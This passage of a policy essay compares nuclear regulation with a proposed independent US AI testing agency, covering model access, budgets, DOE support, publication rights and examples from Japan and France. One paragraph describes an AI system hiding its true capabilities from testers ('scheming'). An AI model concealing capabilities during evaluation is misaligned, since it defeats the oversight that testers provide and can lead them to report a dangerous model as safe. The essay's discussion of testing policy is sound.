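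Reactor manufacturers also held data that the government needed, so the contrast is less complete than it looks. The NRC could get that data because nobody could run a plant without its licence. For instance, when Los Alamos could not determine which plants had vulnerable pump screens, the NRC could require every owner to find out. The 1974 conferees wanted the applicant to prove that a design was safe, and that principle suits AI well. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were considering a milder approach in September 2026, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

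This difference also changes which kind of independence matters most. Separating a tester from the Commerce Department or DOE would protect it from officials who want a model released, but would do little to reduce its dependence on the developers. A small agency without support elsewhere in government might depend on them more.

AI also changes much faster than reactors did. LOFT's first nuclear test came 15 years after the project began, but its results were still useful because plants of the same basic type were running and would run for decades. If an AI test took even one year, nobody might still be using the model by the time it finished. A testing body should therefore spend its money on staff and reusable methods rather than on a large facility built for one experiment. The NRC's accident code MELCOR is a good precedent because analysts can apply it to a new plant without writing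 a new program.

Some mistakes are easier to correct in AI than in nuclear power. A developer can change a closed model's safeguards in days, while a plant owner may need a long shutdown to replace a pump screen. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models.

Testing AI also depends more on getting permission to use the model than on having special equipment. Several teams can test copies of the same model at once, whereas the LOFT reactor could run only one experiment at a time. The best nuclear parallel to an AI tester that has staff and computers but no access to the model is the NRC around 2001, when it had difficulty getting fuel samples from DOE and the manufacturers.

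Testing AI raises two problems that have no good nuclear equivalent. The first is that an AI system could hide its true capabilities from a tester, whereas a damaged fuel rod behaves the same whether or not an engineer is watching. The Risk Evaluation Act includes such concealment in its definition of "scheming", and a tester who misses it may report that a dangerous model is safe. The second problem is theft. If the government collected several companies' model weights in one place, a single break-in could expose them all, so a strong right of access would require equally strong security.

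### A new agency's first year

Suppose Congress creates an independent AI testing agency that opens on 1 January. CAISI's testers move to it. DOE keeps its supercomputers and nuclear weapons specialists, and the Commerce Department keeps the agreements it negotiated to give testers access to closed models. The new agency's budget is $20 million, the amount in the House science committee's bill.

The agency's budget is tight from the start. If it employs 50 people at about $239,000 each, which is what the NRC spends per post on support staff and supervisors, it spends about $12 million on them. The remaining $8 million has to cover computing, secure offices and outside research. Good AI specialists probably cost more than $239,000 each, which would leave less for those other needs.

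Between January and March, the testers can do useful work on open-weight models by downloading them and running them on rented computers. They can also write new tests. They can use closed models only as ordinary customers do, in the public version, after release and with safeguards on.

The agency then has to negotiate its own access agreements, and a developer that fears a critical report has little reason to hurry. If the talks take six months and each of the five main developers releases a major model every three months, ten models will come out before the agency can do any pre-release testing. These numbers are assumptions, but even with three months of talks, the agency would miss five releases.

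In July the agreements take effect, and a tester gets a closed model to produce what looks like detailed advice on building a nuclear weapon. Nobody at the agency can tell whether the advice would work, because the relevant knowledge is secret. The agency asks DOE for help, but it needs an agreement to pay for the work, and its staff need security clearances. DOE's specialists are also busy with the department's own tests. By the time they answer, the developer may have replaced the model.

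At the end of the year, the agency can publish a good report on open-weight models, some late results on closed ones, and almost nothing on nuclear risks. It is more independent of the Commerce Department than CAISI was, but it knows less than CAISI did about the models that matter most.

The NRC had a much easier first year. It had $53 million for safety research, and the law required other agencies to help it. It also took over the AEC's licensing powers, so companies could not ignore its questions.

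The July FRONTIER Act came close to creating an office with the new agency's problems. *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions created the under secretary who would run the system. The under secretary would have had 180 days to write the main rules, including those for licensing private verifiers, with no authorised funding and no special power to hire experts. The bill's June draft had given similar work to CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts above the normal government scale.

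Congress could change the outcome with a few clauses.

| Clause | Effect in the first year | What it would not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to models | Tests before release could begin within weeks | Staff still could not judge secret weapons information |
| Guaranteed help from DOE and the NSA | Specialists would have to answer by a deadline | Developers could still withhold their models |
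| The agency's own research budget | It could rent computing and commission studies | Money could not buy access a developer refused to sell |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | The agency would know who else its contractors worked for | Fewer contractors might be eligible |
| A right to publish | Results would not need White House approval | The agency would have little to publish without access |

Access to models matters most, and Congress would have to define it precisely. If the law required only "access", the agency could be left with the same public version that customers use. The law should specify how long before release the testing begins, whether testers can switch off the safeguards, and what happens if a developer refuses. The Risk Evaluation Act forbids release if the developer refuses. Section 205 is an example to avoid, because it set no deadline and named nobody to settle disputes.

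The next most useful measure is a research budget. With $100 million a year, the agency would spend 12 per cent of its money on the same 50 employees instead of 60 per cent, and it could buy substitutes for some of the help it was not getting.

Conflict-of-interest rules could make the first year harder, because specialists in advanced AI without ties to a developer may be as scarce as the conflict-free contractors the NRC looked for in 1998. The agency would need the power to waive the rules, and it should publish its reasons for each waiver.

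The right to publish would cost the least of these clauses and could take effect at once. The clause should let the agency withhold details that would help an attacker, but bar the White House from suppressing a general finding that a model's safeguards are weak.

### The case against separation

Moving a small team can drive away some of the experts who make it useful. The worry in 1957 that a separate nuclear regulator would struggle to recruit applies more strongly to CAISI, which is much smaller and competes with AI companies for staff. According to the LessWrong post, CAISI's director and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had both left by the summer of 2026. If a few more experts left during a reorganisation, the new agency might be independent but have nobody able to do its work.

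A separate agency would also duplicate work. It would need its own lawyers, contracting staff and secure computers, and developers might have to answer similar questions from the agency, CAISI, the NSA, DOE and a private verifier. The 1974 conferees refused to let the NRC build its own laboratories partly to avoid such duplication. But some duplication is worth paying for in AI testing, because a second test of a model costs far less than a second test reactor and can reveal something the first team missed, as tests by Britain's AI Security Institute have done for American developers.

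The speed of AI development makes delay the most serious objection to a separate testing agency. The NRC opened more than 14 months after Nixon's televised request for a separate nuclear regulator. But keeping the tester in an existing department does not guarantee a faster start. The SAFE AI Act would use CAISI and the Commerce Department, yet Hashim and colleagues criticise it because most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Congress could reduce the delay under either plan by letting the current testers and agreements continue until their replacements were ready.

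Japan's experience suggests that a government can separate the regulator first and strengthen its expertise later. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The government set up an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012, and in March 2014 the authority absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a public body that had supplied technical analysis. The merger brought several hundred specialists onto the regulator's staff, but the main research reactors stayed with the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which also develops nuclear technology. In 2016 an international review team still advised the regulator to attract more experienced staff.

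France's nuclear regulator was already independent and took technical advice from a separate public institute, the IRSN. On 1 January 2025 the government merged the regulator with most of the institute, mainly to speed up decisions as it prepared to build new reactors. The National Assembly had rejected an earlier version of the plan in 2023. Many of the institute's staff had also opposed the plan, fearing that experts inside the regulator would find it harder to disagree with it in public. An AI agency that hired all its evaluators directly would gain the same technical strength and run the same risk, because people outside the agency might not know when its experts had advised against a decision.
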